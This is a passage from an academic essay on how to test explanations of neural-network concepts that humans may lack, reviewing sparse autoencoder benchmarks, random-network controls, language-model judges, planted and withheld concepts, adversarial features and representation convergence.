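Cappelen and Dever also suggest two ways to deal with contents that we can't translate. One is bridging, or finding a human concept that corresponds to the unfamiliar one without matching it exactly. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", but someone who treated one as the other would rarely make a serious mistake. The other is integration, in which people adopt the unfamiliar concept itself by deferring to the machine. They might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes an AI system's red light flash.

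If "gloobish" means "has the feature that makes the light flash", anyone can use the word without learning anything about the feature. Cappelen and Dever instead want it to mean the feature itself, and use deference only to fix which feature that is. Many people use "quark" in roughly this way, relying on physicists to know what quarks are. But Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to an AI system as they do to experts, since it may not have knowledge as we understand it. Even if they can, they would be talking about a concept that nobody grasps. So coining new words for machine concepts, as has been proposed, would not be evidence that anyone understands those concepts.

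### What each answer means for testing

The three answers would lead researchers to treat the million-line program differently:

| Who must be able to grasp an explanation? | Status of the program | Tests it has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An explanation, if it describes the causes correctly and leaves out irrelevant detail | Interventions, and predictions made by running the program |
| Some mind | An explanation if, say, an AI system can reason with it | The same tests, plus new predictions by a system that has only the program's text |
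| A human | Not an explanation yet | The same tests, plus successful teaching |

People can learn a false explanation and fail to learn a true one, so it seems best to judge whether an explanation is correct separately from whether people can understand it. An engineer who wants to detect a dangerous state in a network may need only a correct description that a computer can use, but a doctor who wants to teach students a new sign of disease needs one that people can use too.

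Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. That is right if the goal is to explain networks to people. But even if the principle is false, computers could still test descriptions of alien concepts by intervention and prediction, and engineers could act on the results. People would then have to rely on those tests without being able to judge the descriptions themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about this outcome, where people live in a world built on knowledge no human has.

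Experiments could show how often the definition of "explanation" matters, though they can't settle how people should use the word. If strong explanatory optimism is true, people could eventually grasp a correct account of every important machine concept, and the three answers would rarely lead to different decisions. Teaching a concept to one person is enough to show that it isn't alien. Showing that a concept is alien is much harder, because a better lesson might still succeed where others failed.

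Researchers could test why people fail to grasp an explanation by giving them more time, then notes, then a description divided into named parts, and measuring their accuracy on new cases after each change. If accuracy kept rising, the obstacle was probably time or memory. If people still failed where AI students succeeded, the researchers could limit how much the AI students can consider at once. If the limited students failed as people did, the concept is probably hard because a learner has to consider so much of it at once.

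The recent AI proofs also provide evidence. Mathematicians understood the disproof of the unit distance conjecture well enough to simplify it, but they have so far been unable to write a readable version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If they reduce it to a few hundred pages of ideas they can use elsewhere, Deutsch's view will look stronger. If AI systems keep finding new uses for some part of the proof and mathematicians still can't say what that part does after years of work, it would be a good candidate for an alien concept.

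## Which criteria bring human familiarity back in?

If an explanation can be correct before anyone understands it, a fair test shouldn't favour explanations that people find natural. Familiarity can enter a test through the choice of candidates, the language of the explanation, the judge, or the standard of success. The table shows which of these four routes are present in each test.

| Test | Candidates | Language | Judge | Standard of success |
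|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Partly. Ablation needs only a direction, but an interchange test needs an explanation that somebody has already written. | No. A program of any length will do. | No. A computer compares the outputs. | No. The network's own behaviour decides. |
| Prediction | No. The test works for any feature a computer can calculate. | Usually. Most labels are a sentence of English. | Usually. The predictor is a person or a model trained on human text. | No. The feature's real values decide. |
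| Description length | No. Rules can come from any source. | Yes. The language determines which rules are short. | No. A computer counts the bits. | No. A rule can save bits without anyone recognising it. |
| Teaching | No. The chess study's novelty filter even favoured unfamiliar concepts. | Partly. Examples need no words, but people have to be able to take them in. | Yes. People have to apply the concept. | No. The machine's choices or the facts decide. |
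| Proof | Partly. People still choose many of the conjectures. | Partly. A claim needs formal definitions, though a program can supply them. | No. The checker only applies rules of inference. | No for truth, but yes if mathematicians are judging whether a concept is worth having. |
| Description by AI | No. A verbalizer can describe any activation. | Yes. The warm start teaches it to write ordinary summaries. | Usually. The checkers also learned from human text. | Partly. Reconstruction needs no human approval, but rewards for accuracy cover only claims that people could check. |
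| Combination | Partly. Every test may start from the same familiar candidate. | Partly. Several tests may rely on English. | Partly. Automatic measurements can offset a human judge. | Partly. Somebody decides how much disagreement to accept. |

Human familiarity enters mostly through the language an explanation is written in and the person who judges it. Researchers can often replace both, for example by having a program make the predictions instead of a person. They can't replace people when the criterion is teaching, because a teaching test measures what people can learn.

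### Why every method needs assumptions

In general, we cannot identify a network's concepts from data alone, without any human assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for unsupervised disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means finding the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the size and brightness of objects in pictures, and giving each factor its own number. Unsupervised methods must do this without labels.

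Suppose that d independent factors z₁, z₂, …, z_d generate the data, where d is at least 2. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j (almost everywhere)

In other words, every new factor mixes all the old ones. For example, let s and b be the size and brightness of an object, measured so that they are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

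p = (s + b) ÷ √2 and q = (s − b) ÷ √2

The variables p and q are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can calculate s and b. A method that uses only the pictures can't determine which pair generated them. The theorem also covers factors that don't follow bell curves.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The random starting numbers and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The team leaves open whether the task can be done, because real data may have a structure that the right assumptions can exploit.

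The theorem applies to methods that use only observation. Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing s while holding b fixed, and the effect may show which pair the later layers use. But interventions also require assumptions. Unless researchers restrict which alignment maps they allow, some map will match almost any explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same lesson to sparse autoencoders. They think theory influences every stage of the work, from framing the problem to naming the results. For example, two popular types, TopK and JumpReLU, rely on the assumptions that concepts are directions, that few are active at once, and that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two reasons for adopting an assumption: researchers may expect it to be true of the data or to produce features that people find easier to understand. Only the second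 reason favours familiar concepts.

Some of these assumptions are false for concepts that language models are known to have. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what each type of autoencoder can miss. JumpReLU works best if a flat boundary separates each concept from the others, and TopK works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. But language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that allows for concepts that break either assumption, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

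### Which human judgements evidence can correct

That result supports a reply to the worry about assumptions. Starting from a human assumption is different from making human recognition the test, because the assumption can turn out to be wrong. For example, once people had thermometers, they found that their sense of heat was sometimes wrong.

The reply works whenever a test that doesn't rely on human approval can reveal the mistake. If a researcher wrongly assumes that concepts are straight lines, another type of autoencoder may reconstruct the activations better. A guess about what a feature does is shown to be wrong when an intervention has a different effect from the one it predicts. If one predictor can't use an explanation but another can, the problem was the first predictor.

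Validating an explanation of a concept that no human has doesn't work when success means agreement with people, as in scores based on annotators' concepts, because no further measurement of the network can change the result. The same is true when the only evidence that a judge is reliable is that it agrees with people.

Researchers also have to choose what an explanation is for, which evidence can't settle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Choosing a purpose does little harm as long as researchers state it, because it sets how accurate an explanation has to be without deciding whether a particular explanation is accurate enough.

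*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction between two reasons why several explanations may fit. For methods that only predict, the data may be too weak to distinguish between them, and the remedy is to add assumptions that restrict the explanations allowed. For causal methods, a network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted interventions. When researchers have a choice, the second remedy is safer for unfamiliar concepts, since a restriction may exclude the right explanation before anyone tests it.

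### Recognisable features in random networks

Familiarity can make tests accept worthless explanations as well as reject good ones. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

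Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and on several versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing:

- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its numbers replaced by random ones of similar size
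- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept.

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so no word had a consistent representation. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a label for each feature and then took the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models.

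The sample features suggest why. In an untrained network, one feature activated on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word. Even a random network gives a word the same representation each time the word appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. People recognise the feature because they know what papers are, although the network has learned nothing about them. Other labels were wrong but sounded reasonable. One feature activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", and the Llama model labelled it as representing nouns for people or bodies with authority over something.

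A different measurement did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word w in its strongest examples. A feature that responds to only one word has zero entropy. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few words, a difference that the average score did not show.

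The result therefore doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, nor do Heap and colleagues claim this. (The paper's original title was about what autoencoders can interpret, and the current one is only about the scores.) They tested one family of models and repeated the experiment with five random starts only for the smallest. Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random models, one using very small language models and one using models that play chess. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case because a rare word usually has a distinct meaning, whereas a useful chess idea such as a fork needn't be rare. If so, recognisable features get good scores unusually easily on text.

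*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. The restricted autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). In causal editing, a program learns which features to swap so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

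This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the best results came from autoencoders whose directions could turn by up to about 37° from a random start. Two random directions in such a large space are nearly always about 90° apart, so turning 37° towards a real concept is a considerable step. When the directions were fixed, causal editing scored only 0.57 to 0.62. That is still high for random directions, and it shows that a test without a human judge can also be too easy. With 73,728 features to choose from, a program can probably find some combination that has the desired effect.

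One remedy is to retrain the autoencoder and check whether the feature recurs, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features of a random GPT-2 had high label scores but didn't recur from one training run to the next.

The other remedy, scoring features against human labels, is less helpful here. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Its scores for how well features match human-annotated concepts were among the few that clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from these baselines. Such scores are good for detecting random features, but they would also rule out a feature that matches no familiar concept.

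### Language models in place of human judges

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive, and they usually justify this by showing that the models agree with people. *RouterInterp* (2026) had people and a language model label the same examples independently. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a test that needs no written label. The judge must find the one text in a group that doesn't activate the feature. Scores from people and language models correlated at 0.84.

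Close agreement between a model judge and people is good evidence that the model can replace them on features they understand, but it is a reason for concern on features they don't. If nobody can see what the texts have in common, a judge that closely matches people will fail to identify it too.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measured agreement between people and language models with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 when they judged descriptions of how part of a network works. People agreed less reliably, both with the models and with each other, about whether a plan for testing the description was sound, so the study left that judgment out of its official scores. Judging the test plan matters more than judging the description when the concept is unfamiliar.

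In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for the people who use explanations. They ran versions of five earlier human studies on 14 models and compared how people and models ranked the types of explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

In one of the five studies, which was about teaching, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels. They did best with explanations of what would have changed the answer (63.6% correct), followed by causal explanations (61.4%) and no explanation (59.0%). The language models had probably already learned the real formula, so Kenny and colleagues tested them on an invented rule with feature names such as "x1". Eight of the 14 models ranked the conditions in the same order as people. A random ranking would match one time in six, so this result is encouraging. But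 only the rule's content was unfamiliar, since it still consisted of a few named quantities in a table.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking should carry over. Let μᵢ be people's average score with explanation i, and let eᵢ be the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model is certain to put two explanations in the right order if

|e₁ − e₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people score 60% with an explanation of a familiar concept and 55% with one of an unfamiliar concept, while a language model scores 70% and 90%. The model's scores are 10 and 35 points above the human scores. That 25-point difference in error is larger than the 5-point gap between the human scores, so the model's scores rank the two explanations in the opposite order. The model would then be a poor guide to what people can learn but possibly a better guide to what the explanation contains.

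The argument assumes that the model has learned how people respond to this kind of task. Nobody has yet responded to a good explanation of a concept that no human has, so a model has no such responses to learn from. It might instead rely on how people react to strange-looking text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) offers indirect evidence that such reactions are hard to predict. When models scored texts within a single language, texts that were less predictable to them tended to get lower scores in conversation tasks, but the effect varied across other subjects and models.

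People's preferences are also a doubtful standard for a judge to copy. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters slightly preferred explanations whose claims about the user's tastes and the system's workings couldn't have been true. Language models preferred explanations based only on the user's history. Under the usual measure, agreement with human raters, this difference would count against the language models.

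### One chess concept through all the tests

We can apply all the tests to one candidate from the chess study, the concept behind the bishop move that AlphaZero used to provoke a pawn. Suppose the concept's vector represents something that AlphaZero uses and no person has.

To confirm that AlphaZero uses the concept, researchers could remove the vector's direction from its activations and check whether it still favored moves that provoke the pawn. The concept would pass if this preference disappeared and removing random directions made no difference. If the preference remained, the result would be inconclusive, because another part of the network might have taken over. Researchers couldn't run an interchange test of a full explanation, because nobody has written such an explanation.

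The researchers' descriptions of their chess concepts would probably fail a prediction test. They are so general that they fit a great many plans, so someone who had only a description could hardly predict where the vector scores highly. Rejecting the descriptions would be correct, but the concepts might still be real.

The result for description length depends on the language of the description. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, so at seven bits each (the precision used for GPT-2 earlier) the vector takes 114,688 bits. If the concept applied to 1% of positions, a list of its values would take about 0.081 bits per position. For someone who already had the activations, the vector would be shorter than the list after about 1.4 million positions, and AlphaZero could easily generate that many. But a random direction would describe its own values in just as few bits, so an artefact would pass too.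 In English, the vague description would need so many corrections that it might never be shorter than the list.

The teaching test has produced weak positive evidence. The grandmaster did better after the lesson, but on too few puzzles to rule out luck. A concept that humans can't learn would fail this test even if it were real.

A proof checker would give no verdict, because no one can state the concept as a theorem.

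A wrong description from an AI system could pass because it is familiar. AlphaZero has no language, so a separate language model would have to learn to describe its activations, probably starting from human chess commentary. That model might wrongly describe an activation pattern as the bishop heading for a better square. A second language model trained on the same commentary would rate this description as sensible.

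A combination of tests could do better. Researchers could train AlphaZero again from a different random start, look for a direction that separates the same positions, and remove that direction from the new network. They could also teach the concept to a larger group of players and compare them with a control group. If both networks stopped provoking the pawn and the players improved more than the controls, there would be a strong case that the concept is real, even though nobody could yet describe it.

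## How the criteria themselves can be tested

Even if a chess concept passed all of these tests, we would still not know how often the tests are wrong. Researchers can't measure this directly for concepts that no human has, because nobody has the right answers to check against. They can only try the tests on concepts that somebody does know, without using that knowledge in the tests, and argue that the results carry over to concepts that nobody knows.

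### Planted concepts

The most direct way to test the criteria is to build a network that performs a chosen calculation. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what every part does. The program can be as odd as the researcher likes, such as one that checks whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and no two concepts share the same numbers, which probably makes the concepts too easy to find.

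In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to imitate compiled ones. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in both networks and penalised the new one if the outputs differed. These swaps don't test the parts that an explanation leaves out, so the team also swapped the parts that should do nothing and penalised any change in the output. The benchmark has 86 networks.

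One study used 16 networks with planted circuits to compare five automatic methods for finding which parts of a network carry out a calculation. None of the methods needs a person to recognise the calculation. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison based on circuits that people had worked out by hand was inconclusive about which was better. Planted circuits can therefore reveal differences that human judgement misses.

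A method that fails on such small networks might still work on large ones, though Gupta and colleagues think it won't. In their tests, a method called edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did badly, perhaps because the special training left the networks with unusually small gradients. It might do better on an ordinary network. Success is limited evidence too, since each planted network carries out only one small algorithm.

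In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network whose parts had known roles, then used a program to disable them one at a time and in pairs. The program identified the critical parts and the ones that could replace each other, but it didn't reliably find parts that work only in combination. An unfamiliar concept could easily depend on such combinations.

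Researchers can also plant directions instead of programs. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them, using the correct list length and the correct average number of active directions, neither of which is known for a real network. When every direction was equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of the list. The other three explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the list, with one finding 3 of the 3,200 directions.

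In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about 6% of cases and the rarest in about three in a million. TopK then recovered 43% of the list and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained 71% of the variation. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. This is a problem when looking for concepts humans lack, because people are probably more likely to have missed a rare pattern than a common one.

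In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 directions with more realistic relationships. For example, some directions could be active only when a broader one was. They found that one type of autoencoder could improve its reconstructions by exploiting noise, without learning the planted directions.

The same benchmark can test the scores that researchers use to judge autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on it and added a perfect one made from the planted directions. One score, spurious correlation removal, uses a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears when someone removes the features for the unwanted attribute. It ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. When the test removed 500 features at a time, better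 autoencoders tended to get lower scores (the correlation was −0.64).

Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a property from only a few features, did better because its scores generally rose with the true quality of the autoencoder. But when the classifier used 16 features, nearly every trained autoencoder reached 99% on the simplest tasks, even though none was close to perfect.

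Chanin couldn't run two of the scores on planted directions. One has a language model name the features, and the other edits facts in a real language model. The planted directions are random, so they have no names and don't come from text. This benchmark therefore can't check the naming test, where human familiarity matters most. One way around this would be to plant an arbitrary rule about texts in a network that reads text, then check whether the naming test accepts a correct statement of the rule and rejects plausible wrong ones.

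### Withheld concepts

Planted concepts tend to be simple. Experts such as botanists, radiologists and chess masters have richer concepts that most people lack, and these could serve as the unknown concepts for everybody else. AI safety researchers use a similar arrangement called sandwiching, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes as using a model whose abilities fall between those of its evaluators and those of experts in the field. The evaluators do their best with the model, and the experts can then judge how well they did.

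Two studies come close to withholding a concept. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of the participants knew about the possible signals. These are the median ratings of the faulty classifiers:

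| Explanation shown | Didn't know about the signals | Knew about the signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. Among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it, and TCAV requires someone to supply the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Either way, Adebayo and colleagues withheld a fact about the classifier, not a concept, since everyone in their study knew what a tag or a stripe was.

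*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a task that only experts find manageable. A network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they have to look at features such as veins and edges. The 240 participants saw 15 leaves with the network's answers, and some also saw maps of the pixels that mattered most to the network. All then predicted the network's answers for new leaves without maps. By the last round, participants who had trained without maps were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for those who had trained with the best maps.

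This experiment comes closer, because most of the participants presumably lacked the botanical concepts. But it compared ways of making maps. It didn't test whether the criteria for a good explanation work, or establish that the network used the features botanists use.

The criteria could be tested on concepts that experts know but the evaluators don't, though nobody appears to have done this. One such concept in chess is the opposition, in which two kings face each other with one square between them and whoever has to move is at a disadvantage. The evaluators would know the rules of chess but nothing about endgames. Researchers would give them 20 directions from a chess network that represent concepts like this one, mixed with 20 random directions, and the evaluators would apply each criterion without knowing which were which.

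Suppose a criterion accepted 18 of the 20 real concepts and 6 of the 20 random directions. If half of all candidates were real, 75% of the accepted ones would be real. If only one candidate in ten were real, that share would fall to 25%. Nobody knows the proportion of real candidates for concepts humans lack, so even if the criterion's error rates were well measured, the share of accepted candidates that are real could lie anywhere in a wide range.

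Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners, which would be cheaper. But a language model was probably trained on text about the opposition. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was asked which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation, using three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names and in 48% when other labels replaced them, which is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling the answers. Recall can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell on the invented episodes, from 83% to 25%. The original wording may have contained hints.

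A model trained only on old texts would be a better stand-in. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes one with a nineteenth-century worldview. Asked about computers, it moved from calculation to statistics and produced an image of a "hypertrophied lung". Researchers could give a model like this an explanation of electron spin and test whether it can predict the results of new experiments. They would have to make sure its training data contained no later text. King gives the same warning about testing AI scientists on past discoveries, and considers predictions about unsolved problems stronger evidence.

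Every withheld concept has one unavoidable limitation, which is that some human has already learned it. The design can't include an alien concept.

### Whether the measures agree

Researchers can check whether a measure gives consistent results when repeated before asking whether it is right. Chanin computed each score five times on one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, changing only the random choices within the test. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that chance would be unlikely to produce.

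| Score | Average | Spread between runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Naming by a language model | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Most of the scores look stable enough, but they are averages over many features or tasks. Earlier studies of prediction scores found that a stable average can hide large changes in the scores of individual features.

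Different measures agree less well with each other. When Chanin compared four very different autoencoders, the measures broadly agreed on which were best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar autoencoders, the correlation was only 0.08. On several measures, a different one of the similar autoencoders also scored best each time Chanin retrained them from a new random start.

Low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, or whether any is, because they may measure different things. In the leaf study, for example, Colin and colleagues also scored each type of map for faithfulness, by deleting the pixels it marked as most important and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Faithfulness didn't predict which maps helped people, and if anything the most faithful ones helped less. Someone who used only faithfulness or only helpfulness to choose maps would have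 chosen the wrong ones for the other purpose.

High agreement does not show that the measures are right either. Chanin points out that a measure can also be perfectly repeatable but meaningless, since any fixed calculation on the features gives the same result every time.

### Useful patterns that look like noise

It is especially hard to tell a concept from an artefact when the pattern makes good predictions. The best-known case is from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They altered photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the results. To a person, nearly all of the labels were wrong.

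The new network nevertheless classified 63% of ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly on a task with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every picture of a given kind of object, such as a dog, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would misclassify ordinary photographs, but the network was still right 44% of the time. It must have learned from the faint alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

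Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Later work limits the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that networks that learn in other ways, such as without labels, get much less use from these patterns than from ordinary visual features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered images that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network. A test on new photographs can tell the two apart, because a bug in one network's weights won't help another network classify those photographs.

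In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that non-robust features may be artefacts of how networks process images, even if they are predictive. Artefacts can be useful to people who understand them. The flare in a photograph, for example, isn't part of the scene, but it shows where the light came from. Buckner wants researchers to work out where such patterns come from so they know which to discard and which to use.

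This seems better than asking whether a pattern is real. A doctor, for example, has to know whether the pattern would still hold with a different camera. The new photographs in the experiment came from the same collection as the old ones, so good predictions on them can't show whether it would.

Another philosopher, Florian Boge, argues that networks used in science can develop functional concept proxies, which are internal structures that do for the network some of what a concept does for a person. A network may then succeed because it has a proxy for something real in the data that researchers can't identify. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Investigators discovered this by using questioners who didn't know the answers, which removed the cue. With a network, researchers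 often don't know which cue to remove, so they may be unable to tell whether it has found something real or is relying on an irrelevant cue, as Hans did.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

If two networks that never shared weights form the same concept, it can't be a quirk of one of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks form similar representations, even when one learned from images and the other from text, and that the similarity increases with size and performance. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that increasingly capable networks approach one shared statistical model of reality.

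Recent studies have weakened this claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the tendency of larger models to look more alike on the usual measures. Pierucci and colleagues report that the evidence for overall convergence then became much weaker, while agreement about close neighbours remained. To measure this agreement, a researcher lists the k inputs that each network places nearest to a given input, and calculates

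agreement = (inputs on both lists) ÷ k

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that different networks represent the same inputs as neighbours, but at different distances from each other. Shared neighbours are still useful evidence, since a concept is partly a way of grouping cases. But they don't show that the networks use the grouping, or that each network represents it as a single direction.

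Shared design can produce agreement too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864, so training had made them less alike. The trained models may still share concepts that the untrained ones lack, because a single overall score doesn't identify what the models agree on. But a score of 0.612 means little without the untrained score for comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the result depends on which inputs are used.

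Networks can also converge because they share training data. If most wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, many separately trained networks will learn to use the snow. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that the same altered image often fools several networks because they have all learned the same non-robust features. Convergence is therefore good evidence that a feature is not a quirk of one network, but it does little to rule out an artefact of the data. To rule that out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. For a sign of disease in the retina, they could train a network of another design, then use photographs from another hospital, then change the camera.

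A concept that appears in only one network may still be real. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects to treating the differences between systems as noise. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so a network trained on human games might well lack AlphaZero's best ideas. A concept may also seem to be missing because of the tool used to look for it. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same sparse autoencoder from another random start. A feature that doesn't recur may be an artefact, or the second autoencoder may have missed it.

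Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for a structure that recurs across prompts and datasets, has specific effects compared with matched random interventions, and shows up under independent methods. Researchers would find candidates in one set of data and test them on another with a fixed procedure. This is a research programme, and nobody has yet shown how often it would accept an artefact. Pierucci and colleagues also note that two networks could share a concept that humans still can't interpret.

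### After a test has passed every planted case

If a test gave the right verdict on one planted concept in each of 86 networks, a standard statistical rule implies that its true error rate would probably be below 3 ÷ 86, or about 3.5%. But that figure applies only to other concepts planted in the same way. Chanin says that even the scores that passed every check may be wrong about real language models, because nobody knows those models' true features.

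More planted cases of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because the benchmarks described here use short programs or sums of straight directions, which are the forms researchers already had in mind. A trained network might store a concept as a curve, spread it over parts that work only together, or use some form that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* mentions a similar gap for images, where benchmarks with known answers rely on artificial pictures such as collages of separate objects.

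Researchers could at least measure how accurate a test is on forms it wasn't developed for. One team would plant concepts as curves, rare combinations and other structures, and a second team would develop the test without knowing which forms to expect. If accuracy fell from 99% on familiar forms to 60% on new ones, the 99% figure would not be reliable for a concept found in a real network. If accuracy stayed near 99% through several rounds, the test would deserve more trust, although it would still have been tried only on forms that people had thought of.
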